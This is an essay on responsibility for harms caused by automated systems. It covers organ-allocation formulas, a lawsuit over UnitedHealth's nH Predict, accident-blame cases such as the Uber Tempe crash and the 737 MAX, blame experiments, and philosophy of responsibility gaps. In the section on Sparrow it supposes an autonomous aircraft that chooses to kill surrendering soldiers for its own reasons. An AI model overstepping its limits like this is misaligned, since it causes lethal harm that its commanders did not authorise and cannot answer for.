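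This was much the same aim Britain later adopted for livers, but the American formula covered a longer period and therefore favoured younger patients. Older patients and others objected, and federal officials raised concerns about age discrimination. Both formulas aimed to maximise extra years of life, but they favoured opposite age groups, partly because their designers chose different time limits.

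The system that took effect in December 2014 was a compromise. It gives the best 20% of kidneys first to the 20% of patients predicted to live longest after a transplant. For most other kidneys, waiting time still matters most, but it is now counted from the day a patient begins dialysis, even if a doctor puts them on the list years later. This helped Black patients in particular, because doctors had often referred them late.

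Robinson credits public participation, openness about the rules, forecasts of who would gain and lose, and later audits of the results. He does not claim the process was fully democratic. Most participants were professionals or had a personal stake, and patients on dialysis have little time for hearings.

The public debate about the ranking also did not expose a serious bias in one of the numbers used in it. Many laboratories used an equation that adjusted for race and made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than they were, which delayed those patients' placement on the transplant list. The American transplant network did not ban the equation for listing patients until 2022.

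### A prediction about when care should end

Patients can object to the British and American organ rules because both are public. An American lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program whose workings are not public. naviHealth, a company owned by the largest US health insurer, UnitedHealth, developed it to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs were members of Medicare Advantage plans or are relatives of members who have died. These plans are private insurance that the government funds mainly for people over 65.

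The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used estimates from a program called nH Predict to end payment for care that patients still needed, overriding the patients' doctors. Their complaint, filed in November 2023, also claims that managers pressed staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that would leave about five hours' leeway. UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage. The company says the program helps staff and families plan care, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria.

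The plaintiffs' best-known figure, a 90% error rate, is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. The plaintiffs say in their complaint that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Those reversals are troubling, but the 90% figure doesn't measure the program's accuracy, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and the other 99,800 denials might be nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

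In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those about the insurance contract proceed. *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, published by Becker's, explains that these claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The case is therefore not about whether nH Predict is a defective product.

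The court has not ruled on whether nH Predict denied anyone care. Its main rulings since then have been about evidence. In September 2025 it refused to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the named plaintiffs. On 9 March 2026 it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Those documents could show how often staff departed from the program's estimates, which would be much better evidence than the rate of successful appeals.

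In May the court postponed the deadlines for deciding whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of all affected members. In August the two sides were still arguing over damages. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) says that members overpaid for their insurance, while UnitedHealth wants to argue that courts cannot second-guess premiums filed with regulators. An earlier timetable had expert witnesses giving evidence until April 2027, so a trial is unlikely before then.

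### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

State legislatures acted before the outcome was known. Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025) reports that by August 2025, six states required a doctor or other qualified professional to review a denial of care before an insurer could issue it. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more laws that limit insurers' use of AI.

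Many of these laws let a program approve a request by itself but require a clinician to take part in refusing one. This difference amounts to a judgement about k. A wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial may harm a patient's health. The insurer can pass that cost on through higher premiums, though, so patients may pay for some of the extra caution.

The laws set different requirements for clinicians and insurers. Arizona's law requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent judgement, according to the American Medical Association. Washington's law, in force since June 2026, requires reviewers to consider the patient's own clinical history, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. Utah will require insurers to publish their approval and denial statistics from January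 2027, RISE's *AI health insurance laws* reports. Such statistics could help regulators spot a reviewer who always agrees with the program.

These state laws would probably not have protected the plaintiffs in Minnesota, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans. Since 2024, however, a federal rule has required those plans to consider each patient's circumstances. President Trump has signed an order against what he considers excessive state regulation of AI. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* warns that the order could weaken enforcement of the state laws, though KFF Health News finds support for such laws in both parties.

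### Who can hear an exception

A formula gives the same result for two patients with the same recorded facts, whichever hospital they attend and however persuasive their doctors are. Publishing the formula also makes unfairness easier to find. Attia's group could calculate how the liver score changes with age because the service had published the method. Nobody could have run the same test on the private judgements of seven transplant centres or on the Seattle committee's decisions.

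A formula cannot take account of something its designers left out. Itching, exhaustion and repeated infections can ruin the life of someone with bile duct disease, but the liver score mainly counts days alive. The scheme sets aside about 10% of livers for patients with unusual conditions that suit the score poorly, and ranks those patients by waiting time. This is also a rule written in advance, and whoever chose 10% decided how much those patients' claims should count.

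The national ranking does not cover livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, and local doctors still choose who receives them. The charity PSC Support calls this a "lifeline" for some of its members, because a doctor can help a patient who was not selected under the formula. It wants the arrangement to continue until a new system has proved fair. But local choice also makes a patient's chances depend partly on where they live and how their doctors see the case, which a national formula was meant to prevent.

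The United States handles exceptions for livers more formally. A transplant team that thinks a patient's score is too low for the urgency of the case can ask a national board to raise it, as OPTN's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* describes. In 2019 this board replaced regional boards, whose approval rates varied widely. Its members work from written guidance, which limits their discretion but can fail to account for very unusual patients. Looser guidance would help those patients, but also hospitals that are good at writing applications.

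## Who gets blamed after an accident

The people who write a machine's rules are seldom nearby when it kills someone, but the pilot, driver or technician operating it usually is. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that blame tends to fall on this operator, even if they had little control over the machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs part of the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

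The operators in both of Elish's main cases made serious mistakes, but she objects that official reports and newspapers gave those mistakes too large a part in explaining the accidents. She does not claim that operators are always innocent, or that companies necessarily plan for them to take the blame.

### Three Mile Island

Before dawn on 28 March 1979, two workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were clearing a blocked pipe when they accidentally cut off water that helped carry heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as it should have. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, then jammed open, and cooling water escaped through it. Backup pumps started, but staff had left the pumps' valves closed after a test two days earlier.

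The operators had no gauge that directly showed how much cooling water was left, so they judged it from the level in another tank, which stayed full while the water drained away. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the relief valve, not that the valve had closed. The operators believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted, though nobody died as a direct result.

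Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The Associated Press later reported that the operators had turned a minor accident into a major one, and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end of its article. A presidential commission described problems throughout the plant's management, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

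That is true in a narrow sense, because the core would probably have survived if the operators had left the pumps running. But people had designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor going for weeks while the same pipe gave trouble. If "human error" refers only to what the operators did, the designers' and managers' mistakes start to look like equipment faults.

### Air France 447 and the pilot's duty

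Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the plane. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but one of the two junior pilots pulled it up.

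The cockpit's design made this mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel through his own control stick what the other was doing. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning came back whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

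French investigators concluded that the frozen tubes set off the accident and that the crew's responses, their training and the aircraft's feedback contributed to it. According to Elish, American news reports led with the finding that the pilots had lost "cognitive control". CNN explained only in the second half of its report that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane. In France, however, Airbus and Air France stood trial for manslaughter. A Paris court acquitted both companies in 2023, and the case went to appeal.

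The rules for certifying autopilots help explain the focus on pilots. Regulators count an autopilot as working if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on Flight 447 did not fail, which left the crew as the only part of the system that could have failed.

American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even when another person or the autopilot is flying it. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), an army plane on autopilot was in a collision, and the court held that its pilot still had to keep a constant lookout. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), Elish and Hwang studied the history of autopilots and cruise control and found that the focus stayed on human responsibility even as machines took over more of what people did.

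Such a rule makes sense because a crew in an emergency needs to know who has the final say, and a court cannot usefully punish an autopilot. Elish acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall. But when the rule stays the same while the machine does more of the flying, pilots remain responsible for a job they practise less and less.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last six seconds:

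| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, but predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
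| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and withholds braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

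Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had made the software withhold hard braking for one second. If the car could no longer avoid a crash after that second, the software would only slow it gradually, instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The software did not alert the driver during the delay.

The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking, which Uber had arranged to switch off whenever its software was driving. The two companies feared that the systems' radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes could receive conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre's track tests also found that the system would prevent the collision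 or greatly reduce the car's speed.

Vasquez was therefore the car's main emergency brake, and she was not watching the road. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which streamed a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers later argued that she was only listening to the show and had been checking work messages. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering in time.

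The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber had good reason to know that its drivers might stop paying attention. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Its managers rarely looked at the video from inside the cars, and usually only after someone reported a problem, yet they had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy in less than a year. There were probably more. No one had reported Vasquez, who had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

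The safety board does not assign legal blame, and prosecutors decided separately. Maricopa County's prosecutors passed the case to another county because they had worked with Uber on a safety campaign. In a March letter, Sheila Polk (2019), the prosecutor there, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that her office did not explain why. She also recommended further investigation of Vasquez, according to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019). The board's final report came out eight months after her letter.

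In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Fortune, 2019), but only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

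The case only partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez had more control than the crew of Flight 447, since she could have prevented the death by watching the road. The case does fit in that only Vasquez was held criminally responsible, although Uber had removed several safeguards. One party's blame does not reduce another's, so a court could have held Vasquez fully responsible for her inattention and still asked whether Uber was criminally negligent.

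Other drivers can also be blamed. Uber's test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, and the driver behind is usually legally at fault. Elish noticed a similar pattern with Google's cars and suggests that they may have behaved in ways other drivers did not expect. Judging whether the test cars contributed to these collisions would require knowing how often human drivers on the same streets are hit from behind.

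### When blame moves to the manufacturer

The operator is not always blamed. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses. When technicians entered commands quickly, a software fault could make the machine report that it had not delivered a dose when it had. The technicians had no way to detect this. The New York Times blamed a "Computer Mistake" in its headline. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

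People initially blamed the pilots for the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

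After the first crash, Boeing emphasised that an existing emergency procedure would have stopped the nose-down movements. An American congressman later suggested that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. Blaming the pilots became much harder to defend after the second crash. The Ethiopian crew knew about the system and switched off the motor that was pushing the nose down. But they were flying too fast to turn the control wheel by hand, and they switched the motor on again.

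Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond to a failure within about four seconds. Congressional investigators found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing relied on pilots much as Uber relied on an attentive driver, except that most airline pilots did not know what they were supposed to respond to.

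In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived regulators about MCAS. Most of the money was compensation for airlines and victims' families, and the fine was $243.6 million. The settlement attributed the deception to two of the company's technical pilots rather than its executives. Prosecutors charged one of them, Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

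The pilots' performance remains in dispute. American investigators complained that Ethiopian investigators wrote too little about it in their final report, and the crew had left the engines at high power, which made the wheel harder to turn. But two crashes within five months, with the same sensor fault and different crews, made it implausible that the pilots were the main problem. Investigators often have no such comparison after a single accident.

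### How observers divide the blame

Accidents like these differ in too many ways to show whether people are biased against operators. In experiments, researchers can change who made the mistake and keep everything else the same. For *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked Americans about imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One drove, and the other was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake. Each could be a person or a machine.

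When only one of them made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, whether it was a person or a machine. When both made a mistake, they blamed the person more:

| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the person, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions of crashes | 786 | 16.9 |
| Repeat of the first study, with single-driver cars for comparison | 382 | 17.5 |
| Choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
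| Mock newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| Mock newspaper articles, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

In the first study, people rated a machine driver's blame at 68 when its backup was also a machine and at 57 when its backup was a person, although the machine behaved identically in both cases. This is good evidence that a person's presence can draw blame away from a machine, as Elish's account would predict.

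The size of the effect is much less certain. The last two studies used the same kind of articles, yet the difference was four times as large among paid online participants as in the national sample, a gap too wide to be due to chance. A difference of 2.6 points would probably not matter much to a jury. Awad and colleagues nevertheless worry that juries will be too lenient with carmakers, although in 2025 a Florida jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a fatal Autopilot crash.

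Other experiments point in the opposite direction. Peng Liu and Yong Du described crashes in partly automated cars to about 1,000 people across four experiments, and varied whether the person or the automation was at fault. When the automation caused the crash, participants judged it more harshly and wanted more compensation for the victim. Awad's group, by contrast, found hardly any difference when only one driver was at fault. Liu and Du attribute their result partly to the stronger negative feelings that a machine's mistake provokes. Those feelings could depend on how the story is worded and how familiar participants are with automated cars.

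Using a machine can also increase the blame a professional receives. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed something on a scan. When the radiologist had missed a brain bleed without using AI, 56% sided with the patient. The share was 73% when an AI program had detected the bleed and 50% when the program had missed it too. Doctors may therefore be slightly protected when AI makes the same error, but those who overrule a correct program are more likely to be blamed than if they had worked without one.

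### Blame when the choice itself is hard

People may expect different things of a person and a machine in a moral dilemma. Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015) described a runaway train in a mine that would kill several workers unless someone diverted it towards one. Participants more strongly expected a robot than a human to sacrifice the one worker, and they blamed a robot more than a human for doing nothing.

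Malle's group later studied a military dilemma in which a missile strike on terrorists would endanger a child. More than 80% of participants willing to judge the machines said the strike should go ahead, whether a human pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone had to decide. They still blamed the pilot and the machines differently, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify his choice. About half of participants were not comfortable making moral judgements about the drone, so the results cover only those who were.

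In nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018) found that people generally preferred humans to machines for making such decisions, even when the machine's decision turned out well. People objected partly because they thought machines cannot fully think or feel. They were more accepting when the machine only gave advice.

This is consistent with Awad's results, because someone can oppose giving a machine authority and still blame the human more after a crash. Together, the findings suggest that companies have an uncomfortable incentive to keep a person nominally in charge, since doing so can make a system more acceptable and that person may draw some of the blame if it fails.

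### Delegating to escape blame

People who hand over a decision may also hope to avoid blame for it. Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl ran a laboratory experiment in which a delegated task could harm someone else. People who delegated to a machine escaped punishment more easily than those who delegated to another person. If this holds outside the laboratory, a manager who expects complaints has a reason to choose a program over a colleague even when the colleague would do better.

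In an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl (2018), however, participants were reluctant to let a machine do a task that affected others, and observers were relatively critical of those who did. Observers may disapprove of a person's choice to use a machine but still hold that person less responsible for the harm that follows. The experiment's stakes were also far lower than those in a hospital or a war, where a victim's family might be less forgiving.

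People may behave worse when they delegate, even if nobody punishes them. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid participants according to the number they reported from a die roll. About 95% were honest when they reported it themselves, but only 12–16% were honest when they could give a machine a broad goal, such as how much to favour profit over accuracy. Cheating may have felt more acceptable because they did not have to tell the machine to lie. Cheating on a die roll is much less serious than risking a life, but a vague target can also let an insurer or a commander avoid ordering harm explicitly.

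Some evidence suggests that soldiers feel less responsible when a machine advises them. Adriana Salatino and colleagues (2025) had military cadets act as drone operators who decided whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. Advice from an AI, whether aggressive or cautious, influenced their decisions, and they reported feeling less responsible with it than without it. But an indirect measure, based on how close in time people perceive their action and its effect to be, indicated a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult cases. The cadets may therefore have experienced the act as their own while feeling less responsible for it.

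### When the operator deserves the blame

Operators deserve blame only for what they could reasonably have known and done. The operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments, and the Lion Air pilots' manual left out the system they were fighting. The case against the Flight 447 crew is stronger, because recovering from a stall is a basic skill. But they had seconds to make sense of contradictory warnings, and the two junior pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbus planes.

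Vasquez could see the road and knew the rule against using a phone. Defenders of her prosecution can argue that safety drivers will take more care if they expect to be held responsible for a death. That is plausible for a choice such as streaming a show, but much less so for the lapses of attention that Bainbridge warned about, which even motivated people cannot prevent.

A fair judgement therefore depends on the job as well as the person doing it. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone in Vasquez's position could have been expected to respond instantly. The NTSB estimated that she had more time than that, but only if she was already watching. According to MIT Technology Review, Elish thinks regulators should examine whether the safety driver's role is reasonable. If most careful people would eventually fail at it, the company that created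 the role deserves blame even when a particular driver was careless.

It also matters who can prevent the next death. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each test car, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also rewrote the software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided Herzberg. Prosecuting Vasquez might make other drivers more careful, but none of them could have made those changes.

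## Whether some deaths leave nobody responsible

People had made bad choices before the Uber and Boeing crashes, so the disputes afterwards were about how to divide the blame. Philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps think machines will also cause deaths for which nobody deserves blame, even if investigators establish every fact.

### Why a learning machine might leave a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term. Matthias begins with ordinary products. A manufacturer tells users how a product will behave, and a user who follows the instructions takes responsibility for the results. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users do not expect candles to explode.

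Matthias argues that machines that learn fit neither case. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and could know the relevant facts.
2. Some machines change their own behaviour through experience, so their makers and users cannot predict or control everything they do.
3. Nobody else has that control or knowledge either.
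4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of what these machines do.

He imagines a more advanced version of Sony's robot dog, which learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on. Many such machines learn by trial and error, so the designer has to let them make mistakes.

Matthias accepts that some accidents were nobody's fault even before learning machines. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost. He thinks learning machines will make such cases much more common, and that giving up the machines is not realistic.

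The second premise is weaker for a medical program such as IDx-DR, which its maker cannot significantly change without a new review. Its developers can measure how often the program fails, even if they cannot predict which patients it will fail. Matthias dismisses such statistics because knowing that 97% of lifts run well does not guarantee anything about a particular lift, but a hospital can still use an error rate to estimate what to expect over thousands of patients.

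### Sparrow's war crime

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He stipulates that the aircraft has not malfunctioned, knows the soldiers are surrendering, and has reasons for killing them, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face one when the aircraft does it.

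He first considers the programmers, who may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets. In that case, the army accepted the risk. If the weapon learns and decides for itself, blaming its programmers for its choices would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to punish the commander who sent the aircraft if it truly chose its own target, because she did not control that choice. He accepts that a commander is responsible when a weapon is merely unpredictable, just as an artillery officer is responsible for a stray shell.

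The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that holding someone responsible makes sense only if we could punish them, and that punishment requires an ability to suffer. An army could dismantle the aircraft, but this would punish it only if it could suffer in a way that moved us to sympathy. If it could, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person in danger.

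Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but do not understand them well enough to bear full responsibility. He concludes that using the weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. Otherwise, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin", and the relatives of the dead cannot find out who killed them or why.

Sparrow's argument does not apply to most weapons now in use. If the drones near Bakhmut worked as their maker described, people sent them to a field knowing the drones would kill whoever was there. Those people are responsible for the deaths, much as an artillery crew would be. Sparrow thinks a version of the problem does arise, however, when a person makes the final decision but relies on a program to tell friend from foe, as the Patriot crews did.

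### Blame for taking the risk

One reply is that people can be responsible for using a machine even if they could not have predicted what it would do, just as a drunk driver is responsible without knowing whom he will hit. Matthias himself accepts that a manufacturer may be to blame for selling a learning machine without adequate warnings, though he treats this as a separate matter.

How much people can foresee depends on how many machines they are responsible for. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of attacking someone who is surrendering. An officer who launches one drone can reasonably expect no such attack. The general who approves all 1,000 faces about a 63% chance of at least one, so he cannot claim that it was unforeseeable, even though he could not know when or where it would happen.

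Blame for taking a risk is still different from blame for killing. If two officers launch identical drones with equal care and only one drone attacks a surrendering soldier, it is hard to see why the officer who launched it deserves more blame. The reply therefore supports blaming people for reckless launches, but not as if they had personally shot the surrendering soldiers.

A death may also leave nobody to blame when the risk was justified. A hospital may reasonably replace its doctors with a program that misses fewer cases of a disease. If a patient then dies because of the program's mistake, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. But the same is true of many honest mistakes by doctors, so deaths with nobody to blame are not new.

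The risk reply is weakest when a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. A soldier who shoots prisoners is guilty even if his superiors acted carefully, but if a machine shoots them and its users were careful, it may be that nobody is guilty.

### Control from above

A commander does not control every movement of her soldiers, yet people often hold her responsible for what they do. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) describes Sven Nyholm's argument that people who supervise and direct a machine can likewise be responsible for its actions without controlling what immediately causes them. Others compare the machine to a trained animal, whose owner is responsible for what it does.

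Johannes Himmelreich made a related argument about weapons in 2019. He argued that commanders have control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and that being in command can be enough to make a superior morally responsible. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke also disagrees with Sparrow and thinks responsibility can be assigned through the military chain of command. Senior officers decide what their subordinates may do, so several ranks can share responsibility for one attack.

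These replies are convincing when the supervisor can set limits, see what is happening and step in, but less so when the supervisor has little real control. A person with 20 seconds per case directs a program far less than a sergeant directs soldiers he has trained for months. A commander also usually shares responsibility for a crime with the soldiers who committed it. If a machine took the soldiers' place, either the commander would have to take on their share as well as her own, or nobody would be responsible for it.

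### Blaming the organisation

A company or an army may be responsible even if none of its members is. It can collect more reports than any one member sees, change its rules in response and decide to stop using a machine. Uber, for example, decided how many people sat in each test car and whether Volvo's emergency braking stayed on.

On Sparrow's account, only something that can suffer can be punished, so an organisation cannot be. Since people do blame and fine companies, either his account is too strict or companies bear a lesser kind of responsibility. A fine may also fall mainly on shareholders and employees who had no part in the decision.

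Danaher notes that the philosopher Christian List suggests treating some AI systems like group agents, such as companies, with a form of moral and legal responsibility of their own. This might close the gap in theory, but a company's responsibility works through people, who can apologise, pay and change how it operates. Holding a program responsible would achieve much less unless someone had to do those things for it, and people could use the program's responsibility as an excuse to avoid their own.

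### Accepting responsibility without being at fault

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We would not blame the driver, but we would think less of him if he felt no worse than a bystander. He has reason to apologise to the parents and perhaps to help them.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023), Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby propose something similar for medical programs whose workings nobody can inspect. Under what they call "shared responsibilization", the people involved would voluntarily accept some responsibility for a program's mistakes, even if they had done nothing to deserve blame.

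If someone volunteers to accept responsibility for such a death, the bereaved family has a person to talk to, and that person must try to prevent another death. Volunteering cannot make an innocent person guilty, so it would not satisfy someone who wants the guilty punished. It also matters who volunteers. If a hospital pressed its junior doctors to accept responsibility for a program the managers chose, it would be creating a moral crumple zone, even if the doctors signed an agreement. They would take the blame for a system they had little control over.

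### Whether a gap would matter

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. According to Danaher's summary, Tigard argues that if we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target of blame either, then nobody was responsible and it was a mistake to demand blame. We already accept that nobody is responsible when lightning kills someone, and we don't call that a responsibility gap.

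*Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by examining whether resentment towards an AI system makes sense. It argues that we should treat such a system as an object to manage, and that we can still hold people responsible in the ordinary ways when we do.

Tigard is probably right that wanting to blame someone does not prove that anyone is to blame. But lightning is a poor comparison for a weapon or a medical program, because people chose to use the weapon or program. They may also have used it to replace a person who would have answered for the same act. Even if nobody deserves blame for a death, the people who chose to use the machine should have to explain why the benefits justified that choice.

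In 2022, Peter Königs challenged people who believe in a responsibility gap to explain exactly when it occurs and why it would be bad. The usual reasons for thinking it bad are that people will be careless if nobody faces blame, and that the rules of war require someone to be responsible. Carelessness is a real danger, but blame is only one way to prevent it. Regulators can also require testing, and insurers can charge more for dangerous machines.

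The appeal to the rules of war is harder to assess. Sparrow admits that accidents in war sometimes leave nobody responsible, and he objects only to weapons that typically have this result. Suppose an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as soldiers do, but nobody was to blame for any of the deaths it caused. If respect for civilians is the reason for wanting someone to be responsible, it would be odd to prefer the soldiers, who kill more of them. Someone who still preferred the soldiers would have to argue that armies would become less careful over time, or that civilians are owed something besides safety.

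### Four kinds of gap

Part of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "responsible". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four connected problems, some with technical causes and others with organisational ones. Here is one example of each:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | Sparrow's aircraft, if nobody could have foreseen the attack |
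| Moral accountability | A person who can explain the decision to those it affects | A doctor who cannot tell a patient why a program cleared her scan |
| Public accountability | An official who must explain the decision to the public | A ministry that will not disclose how a program rates people as targets |
| Active responsibility | People who know they must prevent harm, and who are able and willing to | Managers who rarely check whether safety drivers are watching the road |

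Matthias and Sparrow mainly discuss culpability. The other responsibility gaps can arise even when a machine doesn't learn or surprise anyone. A hospital could leave patients without an explanation by using a simple formula and keeping it secret, and a company could fail to assign anyone to monitor a program that works as designed.

These gaps also call for different remedies. Publishing the liver formula made decisions easier for officials to explain, but did not make anyone culpable for a patient who died waiting. Firing a manager after a crash may satisfy a demand for blame without giving anyone the job of preventing the next one. For most systems now in use, the last three gaps are probably more pressing, because they already occur and organisations can do something about them.

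Danaher adds that Nyholm also sees gaps in who deserves praise for good outcomes. If a doctor follows a program's advice and saves a patient, it may be unclear how much credit she deserves. This seems less troubling, perhaps because there is no bereaved family who wants to know who was responsible.

### When people want someone punished

In 2016, Danaher identified a "retribution gap". People who have lost a relative often want the guilty person to suffer, and compensation does not satisfy that wish. A robot that causes a death cannot suffer, and its makers and users may not deserve to. Danaher warned that the public might then look for a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law.

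The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls a similar worry about military robots the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Ordinary people may be more willing than philosophers to accept a machine as an appropriate subject, since Awad's participants readily blamed machine drivers. But those participants had not lost anyone, and people can rate a machine as blameworthy without feeling that justice has been done.

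Whether the retribution gap is bad depends on what punishment is for. Someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve to suffer will see the gap as a loss of justice. Others think punishment is justified only if it prevents harm, and may welcome a case in which nobody has to be punished and engineers can concentrate on fixing the fault. Danaher noted in 2016 that the gap might help people who want to move the law away from retribution.

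### Choices that nobody should have to bear

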